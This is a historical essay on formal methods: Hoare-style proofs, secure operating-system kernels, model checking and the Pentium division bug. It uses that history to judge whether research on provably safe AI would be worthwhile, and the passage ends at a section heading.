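# What came out of formal methods' unmet ambitions, and what that suggests for provable AI safety

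## What the effort to prove software correct set out to do

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing what a system should do and checking whether it does it. Formal verification, the most demanding of them, means proving that a system meets a specification, which is a precise written statement of the behaviour the system must have or must avoid. In the 1960s a few computer scientists began to hope that programmers would one day prove ordinary programs correct instead of testing them. Almost no working programmer did so over the next half century, but the effort produced type systems, static analyzers, tools for checking chip designs, proof assistants and a handful of fully verified programs, and industry came to rely on several of these.

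Some AI researchers now propose building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety. The guarantee may be unattainable, at least for the most capable systems. Whether the research would still be worth doing can be judged partly by precedent, and formal methods are the obvious one.

### One program and its proof

Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which gave the field its standard notation, includes a short example program that divides one nonnegative integer, x, by another, y. The program subtracts y repeatedly, counts the subtractions in q and leaves the remainder in r.

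```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y;  q := 1 + q)
```

With x = 17 and y = 5, r falls from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 while q rises to 3. The loop then stops, because 2 is less than 5.

Hoare wrote claims about programs in the form P {Q} R, now called a Hoare triple. If the assertion P (the precondition) is true before the program Q starts, then the assertion R (the postcondition) will be true when Q finishes. For the division program the claim is:

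true {program} r < y and x = r + y × q

The precondition "true" places no restrictions on the starting values. The postcondition is the specification. It requires that the remainder be smaller than the divisor, and that the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder, equal x.

Four rules suffice for the proof.

- **Assignment.** For P to hold after x := f, the same statement with f written in place of x must hold before.
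- **Consequence.** A triple stays true if its precondition is replaced by one that implies it, or its postcondition by one that follows from it.
- **Composition.** If one piece of program ends in the state where the next may begin, the two triples join into one.
- **Iteration.** If one pass through a loop preserves an assertion, the whole loop preserves it, and the loop's condition is false at the end.

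The preserved assertion is the loop invariant. Here it is x = r + y × q, which the table shortens to I.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = x + y × 0 | arithmetic |
| 2 | x = x + y × 0 {r := x} x = r + y × 0 | assignment |
| 3 | x = r + y × 0 {q := 0} I | assignment |
| 4 | true {r := x} x = r + y × 0 | consequence, from 1 and 2 |
| 5 | true {r := x; q := 0} I | composition of 4 and 3 |
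| 6 | if I and y ≤ r, then x = (r − y) + y × (1 + q) | arithmetic |
| 7 | x = (r − y) + y × (1 + q) {r := r − y} x = r + y × (1 + q) | assignment |
| 8 | x = r + y × (1 + q) {q := 1 + q} I | assignment |
| 9 | x = (r − y) + y × (1 + q) {r := r − y; q := 1 + q} I | composition of 7 and 8 |
| 10 | I and y ≤ r {r := r − y; q := 1 + q} I | consequence, from 6 and 9 |
| 11 | I {the while loop} r < y and I | iteration, from 10 |
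| 12 | true {the whole program} r < y and I | composition of 5 and 11 |

Neither 17 nor 5 appears in the table. The twelve lines cover every pair of nonnegative integers, which no amount of testing could do.

They also leave two gaps. First, if y is 0, the loop subtracts nothing and runs forever, yet the triple is still true because it covers only runs that finish. *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) had already shown how to prove that a program finishes, by finding a quantity that every step decreases and that cannot decrease forever. Once the precondition requires y > 0, r is such a quantity. The second gap is in the specification. The program "x := 0; y := 1; r := 0; q := 0" satisfies the same postcondition without dividing anything, since 0 < 1 and 0 = 0 + 1 × 0. To rule this out, the specification must also require that x and y keep their original values.

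The proof also depends on sound rules. A method is sound if it never declares a program free of a given kind of error when one is present. A tempting rule for assignment, that x equals f after x := f, is unsound because applying it to x := x + 1 yields x = x + 1, which is false. Hoare's rule avoids this by substituting backwards.

### The ambition

The idea of checking a program by proof goes back at least to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing, where Leroy (2021) starts the history in *How can we reason about software?* The larger hope dates from the 1960s. In 1962, McCarthy wrote in *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation* that it "should be possible almost to eliminate debugging" by having the programmer prove that the program met its specification and a computer check the proof. A 1965 version of the claim dropped the "almost" and made the goal "the elimination of debugging". McCarthy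 (1983) quoted that version and conceded that the goal was still in the future.

Floyd wanted to automate much of the work of proving programs correct. The programmer would annotate a program's entrances and one point in each innermost loop, and a verifying program would fill in the remaining assertions and try to prove them. Hoare argued that once people had proved the program, its compiler and the hardware correct, they could predict results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". He also gave economic reasons for proving programs correct. Testing often took more than half the time of a programming project, and some errors could lead to a crashed aeroplane or a world war.

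Hoare acknowledged that the 1969 rules did not cover arrays, files, subroutines, recursion or parallel execution, and expected real difficulty with jumps and pointers. But even at this early stage, Hoare also promised benefits besides correctness, among them better documentation, easier transfer of programs between machines and cleaner programming languages.

### What no automatic tool can do

One limit already known was that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop on that input. Suppose a program H could do this, always stopping with a correct answer. A short program D could then take the text of any program p, run H to find out whether p stops when given its own text, and do the opposite, looping forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. When D is given its own text, it loops if H reports that it stops, and stops if H reports that it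 loops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

The limit on deciding halting also applies to deciding correctness. Given any program p and input, we can write a new program that first runs p on that input, discards the result and then carries out the division above for y > 0. The new program divides correctly exactly when p halts on that input, so a tool that could decide whether any program divides correctly could also decide halting. In the 1950s, Henry Rice generalised this result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

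This result rules out a single automatic procedure that always finishes and is always right about every program. It does not rule out the twelve-line proof, or a proof of any other particular program. McCarthy knew the result and still thought a theory adequate for practical purposes was within reach. The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much. It means that a looping machine must eventually repeat a state, but McCarthy remarked that anyone waiting for an IBM 7090 to do so "is in for a very long wait". The builder of an automatic tool therefore has to accept some limitation: the tool can need human help, miss errors, raise false alarms (warnings about errors that cannot occur), or work only on a restricted class of systems.

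### Five demands, and what relaxes them

A full correctness proof shows that a program does everything its complete specification requires, on every input. To make such proofs routine, as the papers of the 1960s hoped, researchers had to meet five demands at once:

1. *A complete specification.* The four-assignment impostor shows how easily one falls short.
2. *All inputs*, including the ones nobody thought of.
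3. *The real code*, as it runs on a real machine. Hoare had to check that the arithmetic axioms survived three different treatments of numbers too large to store.
4. *Any program*, including those with pointers, parallel tasks and years of patches.
5. *Affordable effort.* Twelve lines of proof for two lines of program is a poor ratio.

Each byproduct of this work, meaning a method or tool that is useful without full proofs, relaxes at least one of these requirements.

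| Byproduct | What it offers | Demand relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Type systems | Automatic rejection of programs that misuse data | Complete specification |
| Sound static analyzers | Proof that certain errors are absent on all inputs, at the price of false alarms | Complete specification |
| Model checkers | Automatic search of every reachable state of a system model | Real code; any program |
| Symbolic execution | Runs on symbols in place of concrete inputs, to find inputs that trigger bugs | All inputs, since tools rarely cover every path |
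| Proof assistants | Proofs that people build step by step and a program checks mechanically | Affordable effort |
| Lightweight formal methods | Formal treatment of part of a system or of selected properties | Complete specification; often real code |
| Verified kernels | A full proof of one carefully designed program | Any program; affordable effort |

Engineers who verify systems treat the choice of method as a question of cost. The slides *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) describe a trade-off between dependability and cost that runs from safe programming languages, through automated testing of stated properties and model checking, to full proof.

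### The 1979 critique

Long before most of these tools reached industry, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that verification was "bound to fail". Their main argument was that a published proof does little by itself to make a theorem believable. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture, for example, stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. They held that confidence comes from what other mathematicians do with a result, which a 1977 conference version of the paper lists as reading it, refereeing it, discussing it, restating it in their own terms, generalising it, using it and connecting it with other theorems. They argued that nobody would do any of this for a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, so nobody would have grounds to believe it.

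The 1979 paper made other arguments, which have held up differently. One was that requirements begin as informal wishes, so the step from wish to formal specification cannot itself be formal. Another was that real specifications are large and change daily. Calculating the French national railway's payroll, for example, took more than 3,000 pay rates. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason why a verification should carry over to a program that differed by one line. They rejected the reply that small proofs would add up to large ones, and asserted "the basic impossibility of verifying" any system fit for a real-world task.

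That last claim was too strong. The seL4 operating-system kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C and a machine-checked proof, is a counterexample, and the AI-written proofs of 2026 have further weakened the argument from tedium. The social argument is also much weaker when a small, well-examined program checks the proof, because people then need to scrutinise the checker and the specification, not the proof. But a specification can still differ from what people wanted, and a checker would have passed the impostor division program for that reason.

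Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, replied to the critique in a March 2025 blog post, "Revisiting an early critique of formal verification". The follow-up, *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), responds to a related attack from 1988, in which the philosopher James Fetzer questioned whether a proof can establish anything about a physical machine. Paulson grants that computer scientists reason from assumptions they know to be false: that the compiler is correct, that the hardware never fails, that nobody can break the encryption. He argues that every such assumption needs attention, but not necessarily a proof. A partial proof can still be worth having. The newsletter Diminished Capacity's *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* gives the example of CompCert, a verified C compiler that runs on unverified foundations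 but that testing found far more reliable than its ordinary rivals.

De Millo and Lipton, both critics of program verification, still defended their paper with Perlis at an online event in June 2021, according to Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021). The moderator defended it too, so there was little debate.

### Guaranteed-safe AI and the argument from precedent

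The new ambition has a definition. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apply the name guaranteed-safe AI to a family of proposals with three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which supplies a checkable proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

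The specification corresponds roughly to the postcondition in Hoare's scheme, the verifier to the rules and whoever applies them, and the world model to the axioms about arithmetic and the programming language. The correspondence is weakest at the world model, because engineers build computers to conform to the axioms of arithmetic, but people, economies and ecosystems weren't designed to conform to any axioms. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, that lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million and 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

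They propose handling unreadable proofs the way proof assistants suggest. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so people need to understand only the checker. They also list nearer targets that need no elaborate world model, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably work only in permitted places. These are natural candidates for a fallback payoff, the value a research programme still yields if it misses its main goal.

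The argument from precedent then runs as follows.

1. The attempt to make full correctness proofs routine for ordinary software failed for decades.
2. It paid anyway, through its byproducts.
3. Guaranteed-safe AI resembles that attempt in the respects that made it pay.
4. So research on guaranteed-safe AI will probably pay too, even if it fails at its main goal.

As of 2026, the failure to deliver a verifying compiler, which would prove programs correct as it translated them, is well documented. *Verified Software The Next Steps*, a set of University of Texas at Austin slides on grand challenges in computing, lists the goal as "abandoned in 1970s". Hoare (2005), in *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research*, revived it and gave the field fifteen years to reach it, but no such compiler was in everyday use by the end of 2020.

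The claim that the attempt was worthwhile is harder to assess, because it depends partly on what the attempt caused. Type systems and bug finders are valuable, but they support the claim only if people would have built them much later, or not at all, without it. Hoare himself asked in 1996 how software had become so reliable without proof. The comparison with AI safety needs just as much care. Software verification could fall short of its goal over many years and still be worthwhile, because its byproducts had decades to mature and each made some program better on its own. Research on guaranteed-safe AI may not have decades, and a tool that makes ordinary software more reliable would be useful without necessarily making a powerful AI system any safer.

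## The secure operating systems that were never fully proved

In the 1970s and 1980s, the leading customer for program proofs was the US military, which wanted to keep secrets on computers that many people used at once. It funded or encouraged a series of secure operating systems (the programs that control a computer and decide what every other program may access), in the hope that mathematics would settle whether they were secure. PSOS, UCLA's secure Unix, KSOS, Autodin II, SCOMP and the VAX security kernel all fell short of a complete proof of their code. They are a useful test of the argument from precedent, because their builders stated the goal openly and several of the byproducts can be traced to them in the records.

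### Why patching was not enough

Early computers ran one job at a time, so locked doors and background checks protected the data well enough. The time-sharing systems of the 1960s held different people's programs in memory at once. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, date the military's concern to 1967, when Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a conference that such systems had to treat users' programs as hostile. The systems had to stop one program from reading another's memory as well as overwriting it, since a spy would only need to read it.

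Existing systems fell far short of that standard. In 1972 a panel under the consultant James Anderson told the Air Force that "tiger teams", groups of experts who tried to break into systems, had succeeded every time. No system could safely serve users with different clearances, and the panel estimated that the resulting inefficiency cost $100 million a year.

Repairs did not help much. Marvin Schaefer worked at the System Development Corporation, a contractor that ran one of the teams. He recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that repaired systems were easier to break into the next time, because the patches generally opened new holes. If a team found nothing, a new team could usually get in within a couple of weeks. In 1980, the Defense Department official Stephen Walker wrote in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* that the absence of known flaws cannot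 prove that a system deserves trust, since there will always be a flaw that nobody has found yet.

A proof was supposed to cover every attack at once, just as Hoare's twelve-line proof covered every pair of numbers. Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who had commissioned the Anderson study, claimed in 1979 that a kernel design could be "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never imagined.

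### The kernel and its two rules

Nobody in 1972 could prove a whole operating system correct. Schell therefore proposed moving every security decision into one small program, the security kernel, which would control all other programs' access to data. The kernel had to check every access, resist tampering and do exactly what its designers intended. If it did, the rest of the operating system could be full of bugs, or even written by an enemy, without leaking data. The MITRE Corporation built a demonstration kernel of only about 1,000 instructions, which made proof look feasible.

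The proof needed a specification, and David Bell and Leonard LaPadula at MITRE supplied the one that most projects used. They distinguished subjects, meaning people and running programs, from objects such as files. Each has a level: unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret. Two rules govern access:

- **No read up.** A subject may read an object only if the subject's level is at least as high as the object's.
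- **No write down.** A subject that is reading one object may write to another only if the second object's level is at least as high as the first's.

For a program that has secret clearance and is reading a secret file, the rules work out as follows.

| Level of another file | May the program read it? | May the program write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Top secret | No | Yes |
| Secret | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential | Yes | No |
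| Unclassified | Yes | No |

The second rule is needed because software may be less trustworthy than the person using it. The military may trust an officer not to copy a secret plan into a public notice, but the officer's text editor could contain a Trojan horse, hidden code that copies whatever the officer opens into an unclassified file. The first rule does not stop this, because the editor runs with the officer's clearance, but the second rule blocks the copy.

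Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every step preserves security. Hoare's loop invariant uses the same reasoning, which meant a verifier only had to check each kind of step once.

The theorem guarantees security only as the model defines it. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described System Z, which answers any request by lowering every subject and object to the lowest security level. Everyone can then read everything without breaking either rule, because nothing is classified above that level. Researchers dispute whether System Z refutes the model, but it satisfies its specification in the same way as the impostor division program, by changing values that should have stayed fixed.

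### How far the six proofs got

The most ambitious project, the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), began in 1973 at SRI International, a research institute in California. Its designers wanted a complete operating system and the hardware to run it. They divided the design into 17 layers, each of which could depend only on itself and those below, so that they could write the proof one small module at a time.

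The bottom layer of PSOS consisted of capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each name an object and list what the holder may do with it. Neumann and Feiertag explain in *PSOS Revisited* that only two instructions could produce a capability. One created a capability with a new name and full rights, and the other copied an existing capability with the same rights or fewer. The hardware marked each capability with an extra bit that ordinary instructions could not access. To show that the design ruled out forgery, a verifier had to examine those two instructions and confirm that nothing else could alter a capability or its bit.

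The full specification filled 400 pages, but the project team suggested in its 1980 report that PSOS might stand for "potentially secure operating system", because somebody might one day prove the design and the code. Neumann and Feiertag concede that the team did only some simple illustrative proofs. A follow-on contract to turn the design into a product ended in May 1981, and the research continued until 1983.

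A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) started from the other end, with the code of a small kernel that could run Unix programs. The group described the kernel at four levels of detail, from an abstract model of access rights down to the Pascal code. For each neighbouring pair, they needed a function f that translates a detailed state into an abstract one. They then had to show, for every state s and every operation, that

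f(detailed operation applied to s) = abstract operation applied to f(s).

In other words, acting and then translating gives the same result as translating and then acting. Verifiers now call this refinement.

Landwehr (1981), in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, reports that the group claimed to have verified 35 to 40 percent of the kernel code. Klein, in *Operating System Verification*, relies on the group's own 1980 paper and reports that the group had completed about 20 percent of the code proofs and 90 percent of the specifications. The two counts may differ in date or method, but by either count most of the code remained unproved. Writing the specifications uncovered significant security errors. The group found the code proofs painful and advised others to wait for better tools.

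KSOS, the Kernelized Secure Operating System, was meant to turn this research into a usable system. Ford Aerospace won the contract in 1978 to put a Unix-like system on top of a verified kernel. Perrine (2002), in *The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS)*, describes a kernel with just 32 system calls, the requests that other programs can make of it. Even so, the verifiers had to split its specification into five pieces for the theorem prover. They verified the specification but connected it to the code only through a few demonstrations done by hand. KSOS was also far too slow. Its builders had hoped for about half the speed of ordinary Unix but fell well short, and the government ended the contract in December 1980. The kernel was later used in "guards", machines that control what passes between military networks at different security levels. Work on a version for Digital's newer VAX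 computers ended in September 1988, shortly after the first user logged in.

Autodin II, a data network for the whole Defense Department, was the largest practical project to rely on verification in the 1970s. In late 1976 the department chose a team led by Western Union, which promised a secure kernel and formal verification. But the request for proposals had not adequately defined a kernel or the requirements for formal specification, and the project ended up in court over what "formal specification" meant. According to Landwehr, the specification was written after the code. A specification written in that order tends to record what the code does, including its mistakes. The network received security certification two and a half years late, and in 1982 the department cancelled it in favour of a more conventional encrypted design.

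Honeywell got further with SCOMP, the Secure Communications Processor. In 1985 it became the first system to receive A1, the top grade in the government's new security standard. But A1 required a proof about the design, not the code, and even that proof involved tedious hand analysis where the tools were inadequate. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original machines and never broke even.

Digital began planning its VAX security kernel in 1981 and was ready for full outside trials only in late 1989. By then the kernel contained almost 50,000 executable statements. Its developers never finished the top-level formal specification, though they were confident of an A1 rating. Digital cancelled the product around 1990, before releasing it.

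### What went wrong

Proof was extremely slow. The Encrypted Packet Interface, a security program of just over 4,000 lines, was one of the few early projects that verifiers completed. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate, based on that project, that a specialist could verify two to six lines per working day. At that rate, and with 250 working days a year, SCOMP's kernel of about 10,000 lines would have taken 7 to 20 person-years to verify. The VAX kernel would have taken 33 to 100, counting each statement as a line. There were fewer than 200 such specialists at the time of the estimate.

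Official support did not always speed up the work. The NSA's evaluation centre endorsed three sets of verification tools, but their developers then had to convert them to run on Multics, a mainframe system, just as users were moving to stand-alone machines. Endorsement also brought export controls. Walker, who had made verification tools the top technical priority of the department's security programme, later complained that the agency had "submerged" the technology without advancing it.

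A second difficulty was that useful programs had to break the rules. A print spooler, the program that queues documents for printing, must read top-secret documents to print them. The no-write-down rule then prevents it from putting a confidential document in the confidential queue. Designers had to exempt spoolers, backup programs and network connections, and then show that each exempt program was trustworthy. Landwehr found that virtually all applications needed such exceptions. SCOMP had about 10,000 lines of trusted code outside its kernel, roughly as much as inside it, so the code that needed proof was about twice the size of the kernel. Asking users to police the exceptions also worked badly. In one experimental message system, users had to confirm any action that might leak information, and most confirmed everything without thinking.

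Even a perfect kernel would have left covert channels, ways of passing information that the model did not describe. Suppose a Trojan horse with top-secret clearance and an uncleared program can both read the same unclassified file. The Trojan horse may not write to the file, but most systems also stop a program from changing a file while another is reading it. The uncleared program tries to write to the file once a second. If the Trojan horse is reading it at that moment, the write fails and signals a 1. Otherwise the write succeeds and signals a 0. This leaks the secret one bit at a time without either program violating Bell and LaPadula's rules.

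Closing all such channels proved impractical, because programs on a shared machine must share something, and isolating them slowed the machine for everyone. Walker described one user who would accept leaks at about teletype speed, on the assumption that physical precautions could control them. A typical teletype sent ten characters a second, so a page of 2,000 characters would leak in under four minutes. Schaefer recalls that covert channels were one reason specialists began calling these systems "trusted" instead of "secure".

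Experts also disagreed about what a proof should cover. The government's standard, called the Orange Book after its cover, appeared in final form in 1985. The government had expected to add a grade above A1 that required proof of the code, but never did. Robert Boyer and J Moore, whose theorem prover had checked several of the designs, called the standard's notion of proof a "travesty". They particularly distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code and another the specification. Neumann answered that proving the code was pointless if the specification was wrong, and that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, its maker would be several versions ahead.

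Neumann was right about where to look for flaws first, but Boyer and Moore had identified a real danger. In early projects at the System Development Corporation, the code was finished before the specification. The company did better with Blacker, a set of network security devices, after it made the specification team also review the code. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

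Better proofs would still not have created a market. Evaluation could take years, so a certified product was expensive and out of date by the time it went on sale. Government buyers who had asked for strong security often waived the requirement. When Honeywell considered a new version of SCOMP, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most 5 percent to the market available at the grade below. Proving the code of Digital's kernel would have delayed the product and raised its price, and the kernel would still have lacked support for Ethernet, the standard office network, and offered time-sharing to customers who were moving to workstations.

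### What outlived the projects

The clearest intellectual product was noninterference, a more general definition of security that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published in 1982. Neumann and Feiertag list it as work done within the PSOS project, so this link is direct. Take two groups of users, H and L, and let w be any sequence of commands from everybody on the system. H does not interfere with L if, for every w,

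what L sees after w = what L sees after w with all of H's commands removed.

The definition covers the file-locking channel. Removing the Trojan horse's commands lets all of the uncleared program's attempts to write succeed, which changes what that program sees. The definition covers leaks through timing only if "what L sees" includes time. Critics found it even more rigid than Bell and LaPadula's rules, since real systems must let some information through. Later researchers developed versions that permit chosen flows of information, and one of these became the basis for a proof about the seL4 kernel.

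For PSOS, Feiertag built a tool for information-flow analysis, which traces where data can travel through a design. The tool checked a specification for forbidden flows and passed the resulting theorems to Boyer and Moore's prover. The KSOS team then used Feiertag's tool on their own kernel.

SRI's later proof tools came partly from PSOS, with several replacements along the way. PSOS was the main test of SRI's Hierarchical Development Methodology, a way of writing layered specifications. An extended version of it began within the project, and the PVS proof assistant later took over most of the methodology's functions. Klein says the PSOS work led to PVS only "in part", which seems right because PVS had several predecessors.

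According to Perrine, experience with KSOS and SCOMP substantially shaped the Orange Book, which in turn influenced the international Common Criteria. At the highest Common Criteria level, Klein notes, evaluators require formal treatment of the requirements and the high-level design but accept an informal argument that the code matches them. The newer standard does let a simple product seek high assurance without offering elaborate functions, which suits small separation kernels because they do little except keep programs apart. In one case Klein describes, verifiers spent two months relating 3,000 lines of such a kernel to its specification by hand.

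An NSA-funded study of how to build PSOS led Honeywell to a series of secure designs, and a company that grew out of Honeywell's work eventually produced the Sidewinder firewall. PSOS also made early and thorough use of modules and information hiding. Both are now widely used in programming, but other researchers were developing the same ideas at the time and would have spread them anyway.

Capability hardware took much longer to return. Neumann and Feiertag repeat a remark attributed to the computer scientist Butler Lampson, that capability systems "are the way of the future, and always will be". Around 2010 Neumann and Robert Watson of the University of Cambridge tried again, with funding from the Defense Department's research agency, and produced CHERI, an extension to conventional processors. CHERI turns a pointer, the address a program uses to reach data, into a tagged capability that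 also records which stretch of memory the program may use. A program that runs past the end of its data then triggers an error instead of overwriting whatever comes next. CHERI is directly linked to PSOS through Neumann and the use of tags, but it also drew on other capability systems, and it protects ranges of memory, whereas PSOS protected abstract objects.

From 2022, Arm supplied researchers with Morello, a prototype CHERI processor, but did not sell it commercially. By 2025, the chip designer Codasip was offering a CHERI processor core for licence, and SCI Semiconductor was preparing CHERI microcontrollers for embedded devices. The processors in ordinary phones, laptops and servers still lacked CHERI, more than fifty years after work on PSOS began.

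## Model checking and its adoption in chip design

While the secure-kernel projects struggled to construct proofs, other researchers developed model checking, which doesn't require people to construct them. It automatically tests a property in every reachable state of a system model. In its basic form, the method requires a model with finitely many states. Circuits fit that requirement better than most software does, and chip designers adopted model checking on a large scale.

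### Checking a lock

Suppose two processes (running programs) share a printer, and a lock must keep them from using it at the same time. Each process is in one of three conditions: N, not asking for the printer; T, trying to get it; or C, in its critical section, the code that uses the printer. A process may move from N to T at any time, from T to C only if the other process is not in C, and from C back to N. In the state TN, process 1 is trying and process 2 is not asking. If the system starts in NN and one process moves at a time, it can reach eight states.

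| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| NN | TN, NT |
| TN | CN, TT |
| NT | NC, TT |
| TT | CT, TC |
| CN | NN, CT |
| NC | NN, TC |
| CT | NT |
| TC | TN |

The ninth combination, CC, never appears in the right-hand column, so no sequence of moves leads to it.

To write such properties down, researchers use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In the version called CTL, AG p means that p holds at every moment of every possible future, and AF p means that every possible future eventually reaches a moment when p holds. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, give two formulas that apply to this lock:

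- **AG ¬(C1 ∧ C2).** The two processes are never in their critical sections together.
- **AG (T1 ⇒ AF C1).** Whenever process 1 tries to enter, it eventually gets in.

The lock satisfies the mutual-exclusion formula but not the formula requiring that a waiting process eventually gets in. The path TT → TC → TN → TT can repeat forever, with process 2 printing each time while process 1 waits. When a formula fails, most model checkers output a path that violates it, called a counterexample. Clarke reports that some people use model checkers only to get counterexamples.

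One repair is to record which process asked first. TT then splits into TT₁, which leads only to CT, and TT₂, which leads only to TC. TN leads to TT₁ instead of TT, and NT leads to TT₂. To check AF C1, the algorithm starts with the states where process 1 is already in its critical section, CN and CT. It then keeps adding any state whose next states are all in the set. It adds TT₁, TN, TC and TT₂, in that order, and then stops. The set contains every state in which process 1 is trying, so the repaired lock always lets it in. With the original lock, the algorithm could not add any states to CN and CT.

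### Why checking overtook synthesis

Model checking began as part of a more ambitious plan. *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (Clarke and Emerson, 1982), presented at a 1981 workshop, proposed generating correct concurrent programs automatically. The programmer would write temporal formulas, and an algorithm would produce a synchronization skeleton, the part of the program that decides which process waits for which. The paper also proposed checking designs that people had already made.

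Synthesis is harder than checking because the algorithm has to find a system that satisfies the formula instead of starting from a given one, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the formula's length. Clarke and Emerson's checking algorithm took time proportional to the length of the formula times the square of the system's size, and a later version removed the square. Synthesis also needs a much more complete specification. Given the incomplete specification of division from 1969, a synthesiser could correctly return the four-assignment impostor. A model checker can find a serious bug by testing just one property of an existing design.

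The logician Alonzo Church had posed both problems for circuits decades earlier, but according to Vardi (2008) the checking problem then received little attention. Emerson recalls that the first reaction to model checking was "mostly one of confusion and disinterest", because logicians were studying whether a formula could be true of any system at all. In France, Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis had independently devised essentially the same method, with a slightly weaker logic.

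The effort to prove programs correct influenced model checking, but largely by provoking a reaction against it. Emerson told Communications of the ACM that researchers were writing "something like 15-page papers proving that a half-page program was correct". This is an inventor's recollection, but it agrees with the 1981 paper, which called proof construction tedious, and unnecessary for concurrent systems with finitely many states, in a passage Clarke quotes in *The Birth of Model Checking*.

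### Too many states to list

The main obstacle was state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as a system gains components. With n processes, the original lock has 2ⁿ + n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ reachable states. In 2ⁿ of them, every process is in N or T, and in the other n × 2ⁿ⁻¹, one process is in the critical section and each of the rest is in N or T.

| Processes | Reachable states |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 |
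| 10 | 6,144 |
| 20 | 11,534,336 |
| 40 | about 23 trillion |

Data can also create too many states to list one by one. A single 32-bit counter has more than four billion, and Emerson suggests that listing them individually may be adequate for systems with about a million.

Binary decision diagrams, which Randal Bryant published in an influential form in 1986, made it possible to handle large sets of states without listing them. A state of a circuit is a string of bits, and a diagram represents a set of such strings as a flow chart. The chart tests the bits in a fixed order, branches on 0 or 1, and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". The diagram stores identical parts of the chart only once. For example, there are 2⁶⁷ (about 1.5 × 10²⁰) 68-bit strings with an even number of 1s, but the chart only has to track whether the count so far is even or odd. It needs one decision point for the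 first bit and two for each later bit, 135 in all.

In *Symbolic model checking* (1990), Burch, Clarke and colleagues built a model checker on these diagrams. To find the reachable states, the checker starts with a diagram of the initial states, adds every state reachable in one more step, and repeats until the diagram stops changing. Burch and colleagues applied the method to a simple pipeline circuit with more than 10²⁰ states, and refinements soon raised the record above 10¹²⁰. But the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. A regular circuit can have enormously many states and still have a small diagram, whereas Bryant proved that the diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially however the bits are ordered.

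In 1992, Clarke's group at Carnegie Mellon University gave model checking a more practical test by examining Futurebus+, a published standard for connecting processors and memory. Each processor kept its own copies of some data, and a protocol was supposed to stop any of them from using an outdated copy. The group modelled the protocol for SMV, the checker Kenneth McMillan had written, and found several errors that the standard's designers had missed.

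From the late 1990s, researchers also used SAT solvers, programs that look for values to make a logical formula true. In bounded model checking, the formula describes a path of at most k steps from an initial state to a bad one. Any values the solver finds describe a counterexample. If none exist, the system is safe for k steps, but a longer path might still reach a bad state. Engineers later used the same technique to find bugs in software. To rule out paths of every length, newer algorithms such as IC3 search automatically for an invariant, the hardware counterpart of the loop invariant that Hoare supplied by hand. These algorithms often fail. Of 840 problems from three recent competitions, *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (2025) lists 606 as solved by its own single-threaded IC3 engine and 516 by an established rival.

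### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, used a faster method of division than its predecessor. It worked out the quotient in base 4, using the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. To choose each digit q, it looked up rough values of the divisor d and the partial remainder p in a table of 2,048 entries. A digit could be slightly wrong, because a later negative digit would correct it. The method worked as long as the ratio p/d stayed between −8/3 and 8/3, and each step changed the ratio as follows:

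new p/d = 4 × (old p/d − q)

If the ratio is 2.6, choosing the digit 2 changes it to 2.4, which is in range. Choosing the digit 0 changes it to 10.4, which is out of range, and the calculation cannot recover.

Some entries that should have held 2 held 0. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the table from the chip under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, five of which could cause errors. Intel had blamed a faulty script, but Shirriff traced the gaps to a mathematical mistake in placing the table's upper boundary. The limits on p/d are a loop invariant, so an attempt to prove that every table entry preserved them would have exposed the mistake. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, wrote that the engineers did have a proof, but it was wrong and testers trusted it. Shirriff doubts this account because it assumes the previous processor used the same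 table, but that processor had no such table.

The flawed Pentium got only about one in nine billion random divisions wrong. Intel found the flaw in its own tests in 1994 and considered it trivial. That October the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed wrong results in calculations with prime numbers and told others, and weeks of bad publicity followed. In a release dated December 20, Intel (1994) offered a new processor to any concerned owner. Intel's 1994 annual report lists a pretax charge of $475 million for replacements and written-off stock. Shirriff thinks Nicely may have been the only person to notice the bug in actual use, so the cost reflected customers' expectations far more than harm to their work.

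### What Intel proved afterwards

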